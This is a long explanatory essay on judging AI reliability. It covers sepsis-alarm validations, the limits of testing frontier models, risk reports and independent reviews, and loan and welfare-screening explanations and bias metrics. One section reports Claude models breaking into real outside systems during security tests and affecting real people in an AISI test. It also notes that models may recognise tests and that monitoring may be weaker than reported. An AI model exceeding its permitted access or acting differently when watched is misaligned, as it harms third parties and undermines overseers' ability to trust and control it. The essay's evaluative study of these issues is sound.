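The model caught 843 of 2,552 real sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, or 12%. A nurse answering these alerts would have found one patient with sepsis for roughly every seven without it.

Even that overstates how useful the alarm was, because doctors had often noticed the illness themselves. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, and the hospital would have had to follow up about 38 alerts for each of them.

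Later tests at other hospitals gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 in external validations of version 1. A single accuracy figure would therefore have meant little to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, while version 1 ran in the background for comparison. They suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor and that its developer had checked it against nonclinical labels. A doctor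 who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises in response partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found itself. To compare the sites, the team set each threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the cases in the analysis:

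| | AUC | Threshold score | Stays with sepsis | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon. Sepsis was so rare at MetroHealth that false alarms, though raised for only 4% of the patients without it, outnumbered the real cases the alarm caught. A hospital also can't simply copy another's threshold. If MetroHealth had used Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would have had many more alerts to handle, and a threshold of 35 at Michigan would have missed many more cases.

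At Michigan, 13% of alerts were correct, close to the 12% in the first study, but the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If these cases are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42%.

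The number of alerts staff would have to investigate to find one case of sepsis also depends on the period the prediction covers. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, it is between 21 and 35, depending on the site. Over the whole stay, it is between four and eight. A supplier could truthfully quote either range, so the claim has to state the period.

Wong, Currey and colleagues point to weaknesses in their own test. The definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order these, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died, so a hospital that buys the model to save lives still lacks evidence that it does. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still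 using version 1.

### Models whose worst failures are rare

The Michigan team could count errors because sepsis is common. The worst harms people fear from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, include helping someone make a biological weapon and sabotaging the company that runs them. Such harms are too rare and too severe for anyone to wait for enough cases to calculate a rate.

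Ordinary testing can establish little here. If a model has a probability *p* of failing on each task, the probability that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a model that performs a hundred million tasks a day could still fail about a hundred times a day.

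The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. The company found the fourth in that set, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A rate of four in 481 million may understate how often the models would do this when given the opportunity, because all four cases happened after a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet, and many of the other transcripts may have involved no such connection.

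The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different rate when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Neither figure is the model's failure rate in ordinary use, so, as with the sepsis alarm, any claim based on them has to state the test conditions.

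A frontier model may recognise a test and act differently, which a sepsis model can't do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and describes using three methods together: fixed sets of test questions for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each method falls short.

### An argument in place of a count

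Developers therefore combine test results with other evidence in a written argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to make this argument about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, their behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than it believes.

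Numbering the claims makes the argument easier to challenge, which is an advantage over a general assurance. The report also includes Claude's assessment of the argument, but a review by the system under examination isn't independent.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested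 to them that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

A developer can't rely on this reassurance for long. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but developers have to show that each new model is too weak, and they are running out of tests that can show it. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. It judged from other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

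The August report also shows that a published rating can be wrong for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content. Readers of the earlier rating could not have known about the gap.

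### What an outside auditor would have to do

More outside checks may be coming. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but no deadline has been set for the auditors to finish.

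The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor may start a month before there is a standard to audit against. If a company writes its own standard, the auditor can confirm that the company followed it without finding out whether the standard is good enough.

METR's work shows how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company provided far more data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.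 By contrast, redactions removed almost nothing important to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR deserves credit for stating what access it had and who could censor it, because this lets readers decide how much weight to give the result. Readers could use the same information to judge an audit under the accord. An auditor who reads a company's safety case and finds it consistent has reviewed the company's argument without testing the model. To repeat the test, as AISI did with Mythos 5, the auditor has to run the model, choose the conditions and be free to publish an unwelcome result.

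### Can an opaque system be trustworthy?

A system is opaque when nobody can follow how it gets from input to output, which is true of every frontier model. Some people argue that such a system can't be trustworthy however well it does in tests, because test results describe past cases, and relying on the system tomorrow requires a reason to think that tomorrow's cases will be similar. They say that someone who knows why a system works can predict when it will stop working. For example, anyone who knew that the first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor could have foreseen that it would often raise the alarm too late to be useful, whatever its AUC.

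London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replies that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still aren't sure why it works. Patients had good reason to rely on both drugs because doctors had carefully observed their effects.

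The sepsis models support London's view. Version 1 was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is simple enough in form for a person to follow. Version 2 combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, but it performed better at all four health systems. A well-designed test could also expose the problem with antibiotics without anyone examining how the model works. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how well each version predicted sepsis before doctors showed any sign of suspecting it. Version 2 still performed moderately well, but version 1 did not.

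But the comparison with medicines has limits. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, whereas a provider can replace a model overnight and hospitals retune theirs, so old test results may describe a different product. A drug trial can also detect only effects that are common enough to appear in it. No trial is large enough to detect a catastrophic failure that may happen once in a hundred million tasks, and waiting for the first case is unacceptable.

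Some researchers want to understand models for this reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes that researchers at the Alignment Research Center will be able to track the structure a model acquires in training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without having to observe one such failure. This is a research programme, not yet a method that an auditor could use.

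London's reply works for systems like the sepsis alarm. An opaque system can be trustworthy if its failures happen often enough to be counted, its conditions of use stay close to those of the test, and somebody repeats the test after each change. For catastrophic failures of frontier models, the evidence has to come from limits on what the model can do, safeguards that would contain a failure, or an understanding of the model, because counting failures can't provide it. METR based its judgement mostly on the first. Once the models are capable enough to do serious damage, opacity will be a much stronger objection to them than it is to a sepsis alarm.

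### When an explanation or a report replaces the test

Researchers give more attention to explanations than to tests. The survey *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 47 publications about "transparency and explainability" and 21 about "robustness and accuracy", which it treats separately. The survey was not meant to be exhaustive, so the proportion is only suggestive, but it fits Duenser and Douglas's finding that researchers connect trust with explanation far more often than with reliability.

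A list of the factors behind each score doesn't show that a sepsis alarm works. If a hospital asks for evidence, the supplier might show a screen with such a list, naming factors such as a high pulse, low blood pressure or a recent antibiotic order. Doctors might find it convincing because each factor makes medical sense. But Version 1 could have come with a list like that, with every entry correct, and still missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan. Whether the list helps doctors decide when to follow an alert is a separate question that requires an experiment with doctors.

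The supplier might instead hand over a long report, such as a validation summary or a system card (a developer's description of its model). The report may contain test results, and the hospital should look for the number of cases, where they came from, how the testers defined a right answer, the threshold for an alert, and the numbers of false alarms and missed cases at that threshold. If the report gives an AUC but no threshold, the hospital can't work out how many alerts its nurses would get or how many would be right. If all the data came from the developer's own customers and the developer did the analysis, the report doesn't show that anyone independent has repeated the test.

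The buyer of a frontier model can't ask for a count of catastrophes, but it can ask which claims in the safety argument rest on tests, who ran those tests, and what result would have made the company delay the release. It can also ask whether the outside reviewers ran the model themselves. If they only read the company's report, they add a second opinion on the argument but no new test results.

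## Explaining a single decision

A bank that has tested its credit model thoroughly still has to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. How well it can do this depends largely on the kind of model it chose. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output, so the bank can get the reasons directly from the model. For a more complicated model, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

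### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for interpretable models, mainly out of concern for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. If a post-hoc explanation agreed with a complicated model in every case, nobody would need the model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of those affected.

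An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score that used only those two, in a way a linear model couldn't capture, might have produced the same pattern. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a person who challenges a post-hoc explanation of a decision is challenging an approximation that a different system built.

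Simple models also give clerks fewer chances to make data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half the forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

The main argument for post-hoc explanations is that they let organisations use the most accurate models. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. A less accurate credit model turns away more people who would have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to make up for that. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) add in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that most people have no use for an account of a model's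 inner workings. Even a tiny neural network they trained had 941 weights. An applicant can understand a statement about her own income, and the bank can give her one without revealing trade secrets. Post-hoc methods also work on a model that the bank bought and can't change.

Rudin disputes that complex models are much more accurate when the data come in meaningful columns, such as income and age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between explainability and accuracy as contentious in the literature.

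The accuracy lost by using interpretable rules may also vary from case to case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared interpretable rules for allocating donated kidneys with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 21,574 cases. The rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost for kidneys with two certifications in the system's scheme, and most of the extra error came from kidneys with only one. The system used XGBoost for cases that the rules couldn't settle. A bank could do the same, but applicants with hard cases would then get post-hoc explanations, and they may have the most reason to dispute the result.

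*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises testing the accuracy of an interpretable model instead of assuming it. A bank can do this easily by training an interpretable model and an opaque one on the same past loans, then comparing their errors at the threshold it plans to use. If the difference is small, the bank has little reason to choose the opaque model. With scans or free text, a post-hoc explanation will more often be the only practical option.

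### One curve per input

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an interpretable model designed to be about as accurate as the complicated ones. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of repayment, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve for one input, such as income. The curve's height at a given income is the amount that income adds to the score. To score an applicant, the computer looks up one height per input and adds them. The bank can inspect the curves before it lends to anyone. If the income curve dips at 50,000, staff can ask whether the dip is real or an accident of the data.

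Boosting builds a model out of many small corrections. In an EBM, each correction uses a single input. Training takes the inputs in turn, in steps so small that the order doesn't matter. The corrections for income add up to the income curve. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which improves accuracy, but a reader then has to look at a grid for each pair as well as the curves.

Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with other models on five datasets, using the AUC, the ranking measure described for the sepsis alarm. The EBM tied with the best complicated model at 0.928 in predicting who has a high income. It scored 0.975 in detecting credit fraud, slightly below XGBoost at 0.981. It clearly did best on heart disease, but that dataset had only 303 patients, so the result may be luck. The team had built the EBM software and ran every model on its default settings, so a buyer shouldn't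 treat the comparison as settled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but the order of the methods was much less predictable for sorting cases into classes, which is what a loan decision does.

### A refusal worked through

Suppose a bank's model has three inputs, and the curve for each is a straight line. The model adds up the inputs' contributions to the log-odds of repaying, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying. Log-odds can take any value, so every sum converts to a valid probability. An applicant who is average in every respect has log-odds of 1.0, or a 73% chance of repaying. The bank lends if the chance is at least 60%, or log-odds of about 0.405.

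| | This applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 40,000 | 0.04 per thousand | −0.4 |
| Debt ratio | 45% | 30% | −0.06 per point | −0.9 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 3 | 0.10 per year | +0.2 |

Her log-odds are 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.1, which gives her a 47.5% chance of repaying, and the bank turns her down. Her debt ratio lowers her log-odds the most, by 0.9.

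The last column contains feature attributions, which measure how much each input moved the output away from a chosen baseline. The baseline here is the average applicant, and a different baseline would give different numbers. If the bank instead compared her with the average approved applicant, and that applicant had been in the job for six years, her five years would count against her.

### Dividing the credit between inputs

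These attributions were easy to calculate because the model is linear, meaning that each input has a fixed weight whatever the others are. In most models the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no obvious way to divide the result between them. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to do it. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

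The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in that average when input i is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of revealing the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change from revealing input i, taken over every possible order.

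Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP. They proved that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions: the attributions and the baseline add up to the output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when its effect on the model grows.

An input's Shapley value is its share of the credit or blame, which can differ from what the applicant would gain by changing that input. Suppose the bank's model took off a further 0.6 for anyone with both a low income and a high debt ratio, and the bank compared her with someone who has neither. When the inputs are added one at a time, the second of these two triggers the whole penalty. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each is assigned −0.3 of it. But she would get back the full 0.6 by fixing either one.

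The attributions in the loan table are Shapley values on two assumptions: the model is linear and the inputs are independent of one another. Under these assumptions the long formula reduces to the weight times the distance from the average. Real incomes and debt ratios are correlated, and then it matters how the bank calculates v(S). Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing so:

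- The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs as if they had nothing to do with the known ones. The loan table would stay as it is, but for other models the calculation may rely on combinations that hardly exist, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.
- The observational version fills them in from people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs. Correlated inputs then share the credit, and even an input that the model doesn't use can get some. Chen and colleagues found this for body mass index in a model of mortality that used waist size but not body mass index.

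"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends the interventional version of Shapley values for explaining a refused loan, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's model. The paper tests this on data from the lending site LendingClub by resetting applicants' inputs to the average one at a time, starting with the largest attribution. Predicted risk of default fell much faster when the order followed the interventional values than when it followed the observational ones. A bank that sends out Shapley values should state which version and baseline it used, since two honest analysts who chose differently could give the same applicant different reasons.

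### What would have to change

The court in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggested a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. To find the smallest such change, Wachter and colleagues search for a set of inputs x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x describes the applicant as she is now, f is the model, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises large changes. In practice, the computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target.

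The invented applicant needs log-odds of 0.405 and has −0.1, so she is 0.505 short. Each point off her debt ratio adds 0.06, so she could close the gap by cutting the ratio by 8.4 points, to about 36.5%. Each extra thousand in income adds 0.04, so she could also close it by earning about 42,700. Waiting five years would not be enough. She would then have been in the job for ten years, but her estimated chance of repaying would be 59.9%, and the bank would refuse her again because it requires 60%.

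The choice of d determines which of these is nearest. If incomes typically vary by 20,000 and debt ratios by 10 points, the rise in income is the smaller change relative to the usual spread. If incomes vary by only 10,000, the cut in debt is smaller. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. Their first distance measure favoured changes to students' earlier grades only because those grades were on a narrower scale than the entrance exam. It also gave one student a race of −0.65, although the data coded race as 0 or 1. The team fixed the scale by dividing each input by its standard deviation, and restricted race to those two values.

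The independence assumption matters here too. Suppose the debt ratio is the applicant's yearly debt payments divided by her income. She pays 13,500 a year, so a higher income would also lower her ratio, and she would reach the threshold at about 34,300. The bank's counterfactual gives 42,700, which is correct only if her ratio stays the same as her income rises. Wachter and colleagues knowingly leave out such links between variables. They argue that an accurate model of cause and effect is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that an applicant checking her file for errors doesn't need one.

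Lenders often send attributions where an applicant might expect a counterfactual. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) write that many companies meet their legal duty to give reasons by listing the inputs with the highest attributions. They tested such lists on three public credit datasets. On one of them, with a simple logistic regression, 41.0% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one input, 36.8% only by changing several, and 22.2% not at all. Of the four-item lists based on SHAP, 77.3% included no input that the applicant could have changed by itself to win approval.

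Much of that 77.3% is due to the model, because 59% of the refused applicants had no single change open to them. But even among the 41% who had one, only a little over half got a list that included such a change. The lists may still have accurately described what affected the score, but an applicant who reads one as advice is using it for something that attributions don't measure.

### What the explanation leaves out

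The hypothetical applicant now knows which inputs counted, by how much, and what would have changed the result. She doesn't know whether the model predicts well, which would mean that about 47 or 48 in every 100 applicants with her score repay. Every number in the table would be the same if 80 of them repaid. She also doesn't know whether the bank tells applicants, its own staff or a regulator how the model performs.

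*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision, from a "safety and performance explanation", which covers what the organisation did to make the system accurate and reliable. Neither the loan table nor the list of factors behind a sepsis alarm can answer a question about reliability. To detect a rationale explanation offered as evidence of reliability, a checker can ask which numbers in it would change if the model's forecasts were no better than chance, and in the loan example none would.

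### When a correct counterfactual misleads

Because the loan example used straight lines, an applicant could safely go further than the advice. If a debt ratio of 36.5% is good enough, so is 30%. More complicated models don't always behave this way. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant in real credit data whom a tree-based model would approve if she used 66% of her available credit, but not if she used 55%. For another applicant, whose monthly income was 4,100, the only change in income that would get him the loan was a fall of at least 581.

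*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes what an applicant assumes when she acts on a counterfactual. In its example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save the extra money, and apply again at 34. By then her age and income will also have changed, and the counterfactual was correct only for someone aged 32 who earns $50,000.

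Her plan relies on the first two conditions below, and she may also assume the third. Let f be the model's score, t the approval threshold, x₀ the applicant and x_C the counterfactual.

- Monotonicity means that going further than the advice does no harm. If the advice is to raise input j, then f(x_C + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ stands for a rise of one unit in that input alone.
- Stability of the counterfactual means that small changes in other inputs do no harm either. There is a range for each input around x_C within which f(x) ≥ t.
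- Stability around the input means that the same advice works for similar people. There is a range for each input around x₀ within which the bank refuses everyone, and the same change would get everyone approved: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀).

Günther and colleagues show that all three can fail in a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. They also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, meaning it doesn't narrow down how the model treats anyone else. Monotonicity alone can't make up for this. The proof covers continuous models and relies on the fact that a continuous function can pass through any finite number of points, so learning that the model approves one more point doesn't restrict its behaviour anywhere else. Either kind of stability is enough to make the counterfactual informative, although the ranges may be too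 narrow to be useful.

### Explanation cards

They propose that whoever provides the explanation find these ranges and write them down. An explanation card lists the decision, the counterfactual, the conditions under which the advice holds, the changes that could invalidate it, and the similar applicants to whom it applies. On one of their cards, based on German credit data, an applicant without savings is advised to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice holds for any larger sum, as long as he doesn't open a checking account. A new job or another dependant might change the result. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could lead to a refusal, and he could not have learned this from the counterfactual alone.

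A card would help the invented applicant as well, even though her bank's model is linear. The nearest counterfactual is always at the edge of approval, so with a debt ratio of 36.5% she would lose the loan if her income fell by little more than 100. The bank could instead tell her that a ratio of 35% will be enough as long as she earns at least 27,700 and stays in her job. Staying in her job matters more. If she moved to a new job that paid 36,000 and used the money to get her debt ratio down to 35%, she would lose her credit for five years' service and reach only 56%, and the bank would still refuse her.

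Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Software can plot the SHAP value for age across many patients, and if the points rise, the doctor will probably conclude that predicted risk rises with age. This is true when the model adds up one curve per input, as an EBM without pairwise terms does, because the SHAP value is then the height of the curve relative to its average. In other models, changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs. The paper includes a patient for whom the points rise with age while the prediction falls. The card therefore adds two lines, calculated from the patient and others like him, that mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction as age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge the effect of age.

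The loan card came from a single decision tree, whose branches directly give the ranges within which the decision stays the same. A bank with a more complicated model has to search for those ranges and may find that they are tiny. To be accurate, the card would then have to include a warning that its advice is close to useless, which the bank may be reluctant to print. The ranges also apply only to the current model, so a bank that retrains it before the applicant reapplies would have to honour the old card or issue a new one. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that people who receive a card draw fewer wrong conclusions than those who get only the bare explanation.

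## Measuring a bias and explaining where it comes from

A refused applicant can learn from an explanation which entries in her file counted against her, but not whether the model makes more mistakes about people like her. That kind of bias is a pattern across many decisions, so someone has to find it by counting the mistakes in each group, and then explain what causes it.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented example. The city began designing the model in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city chose an explainable boosting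 machine, an interpretable type of model that adds up a curve for each input. It tested the model for bias, tried to correct the bias it found, ran a pilot, and abandoned the project in November 2023.

Most of the figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology published by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model from the city. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

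### Why no single explanation reveals a bias

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including whether an applicant had applied for or received benefits before, their total assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. Suppose the model flags an applicant with a foreign passport, and the explanation lists her four addresses and an earlier benefit claim. The explanation is faithful, because the model did add up those contributions. But the model has no input for nationality, so if she asked what would have happened had she been Dutch, the score and the explanation would be the same. Any model without that input passes this test, even if it makes many more mistakes about applicants of one nationality than another.

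The inequality comes from how the entries are distributed between the groups and how often a flag is wrong. A single wrongly flagged applicant is no evidence of it, since the model wrongly flagged people in every group. The city's first model wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones, a gap of four percentage points. With only 100 applicants in each group, the standard error of that gap is about five points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

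A model that anyone can read may therefore still discriminate. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple rule-based algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to help select students for checks, and the algorithm contributed to indirect discrimination. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual for its own developers, argues that explainable models let staff check whether decisions rest on correct assumptions, which "enhances the overall trustworthiness" of the city's systems. Reading the curves can expose a bad assumption, but it doesn't show how many people in each group the model gets wrong. A supplier who answers a question about bias by showing that its model is explainable and doesn't use nationality still hasn't provided those error counts.

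### One model, four measures

The count needs four numbers for each group. The table applies the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model to 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and needed investigating | 353 | 209 |
| Flagged, but did not need it | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but needed investigating | 244 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and did not need it | 226 | 393 |

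The model flagged 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 403 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. It flagged 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 needed no investigation. These numbers yield four common measures of bias:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | All flagged ÷ everyone | 53% | 35% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 18% | 14% |
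| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ those who needed no investigation | 44% | 26% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33% | 40% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. The difference was largest among people whose applications were in order, where the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Someone looking only at the people under investigation would therefore conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch.

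Both conclusions follow from the same counts. The base rate, the share of people who needed investigating, was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. A flag is more often right in a group where more people need investigating. These base rates depend on human judgements of who needed investigating. They are also far higher than in the city's daily work, where caseworkers flagged around 7% of people, so they are weak evidence about welfare applicants in general.

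Anyone who receives a bias report should ask for the four counts and the formulas, because metric names are unreliable. The handbook labels the flag rate formula "Positive Predictive Value", which normally means the share of flags that are right. "False positive rate" and "false positive share" are even easier to mix up, and for this model the gap between the groups is 18 points on one measure and 4 on the other.

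### When the measures have to conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that shows when such a conflict is unavoidable. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people needing investigation whom the model misses. The share of the group that the model wrongly flags is FPR × (1 − *p*), and the share it rightly flags is (1 − FNR) × *p*. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, which is also FDR / (1 − FDR). Rearranging gives

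FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44%, and for Dutch applicants 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26%.

If two groups had the same FDR, FPR and FNR, everything in the equation except *p* would be the same for both, so *p* would have to be the same too. The three measures therefore can't all be equal across the groups if the base rates differ and the model flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each group. The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It also disappears for a model that misses some cases but never flags anyone wrongly, because FPR and FDR are then both zero whatever the base rates.

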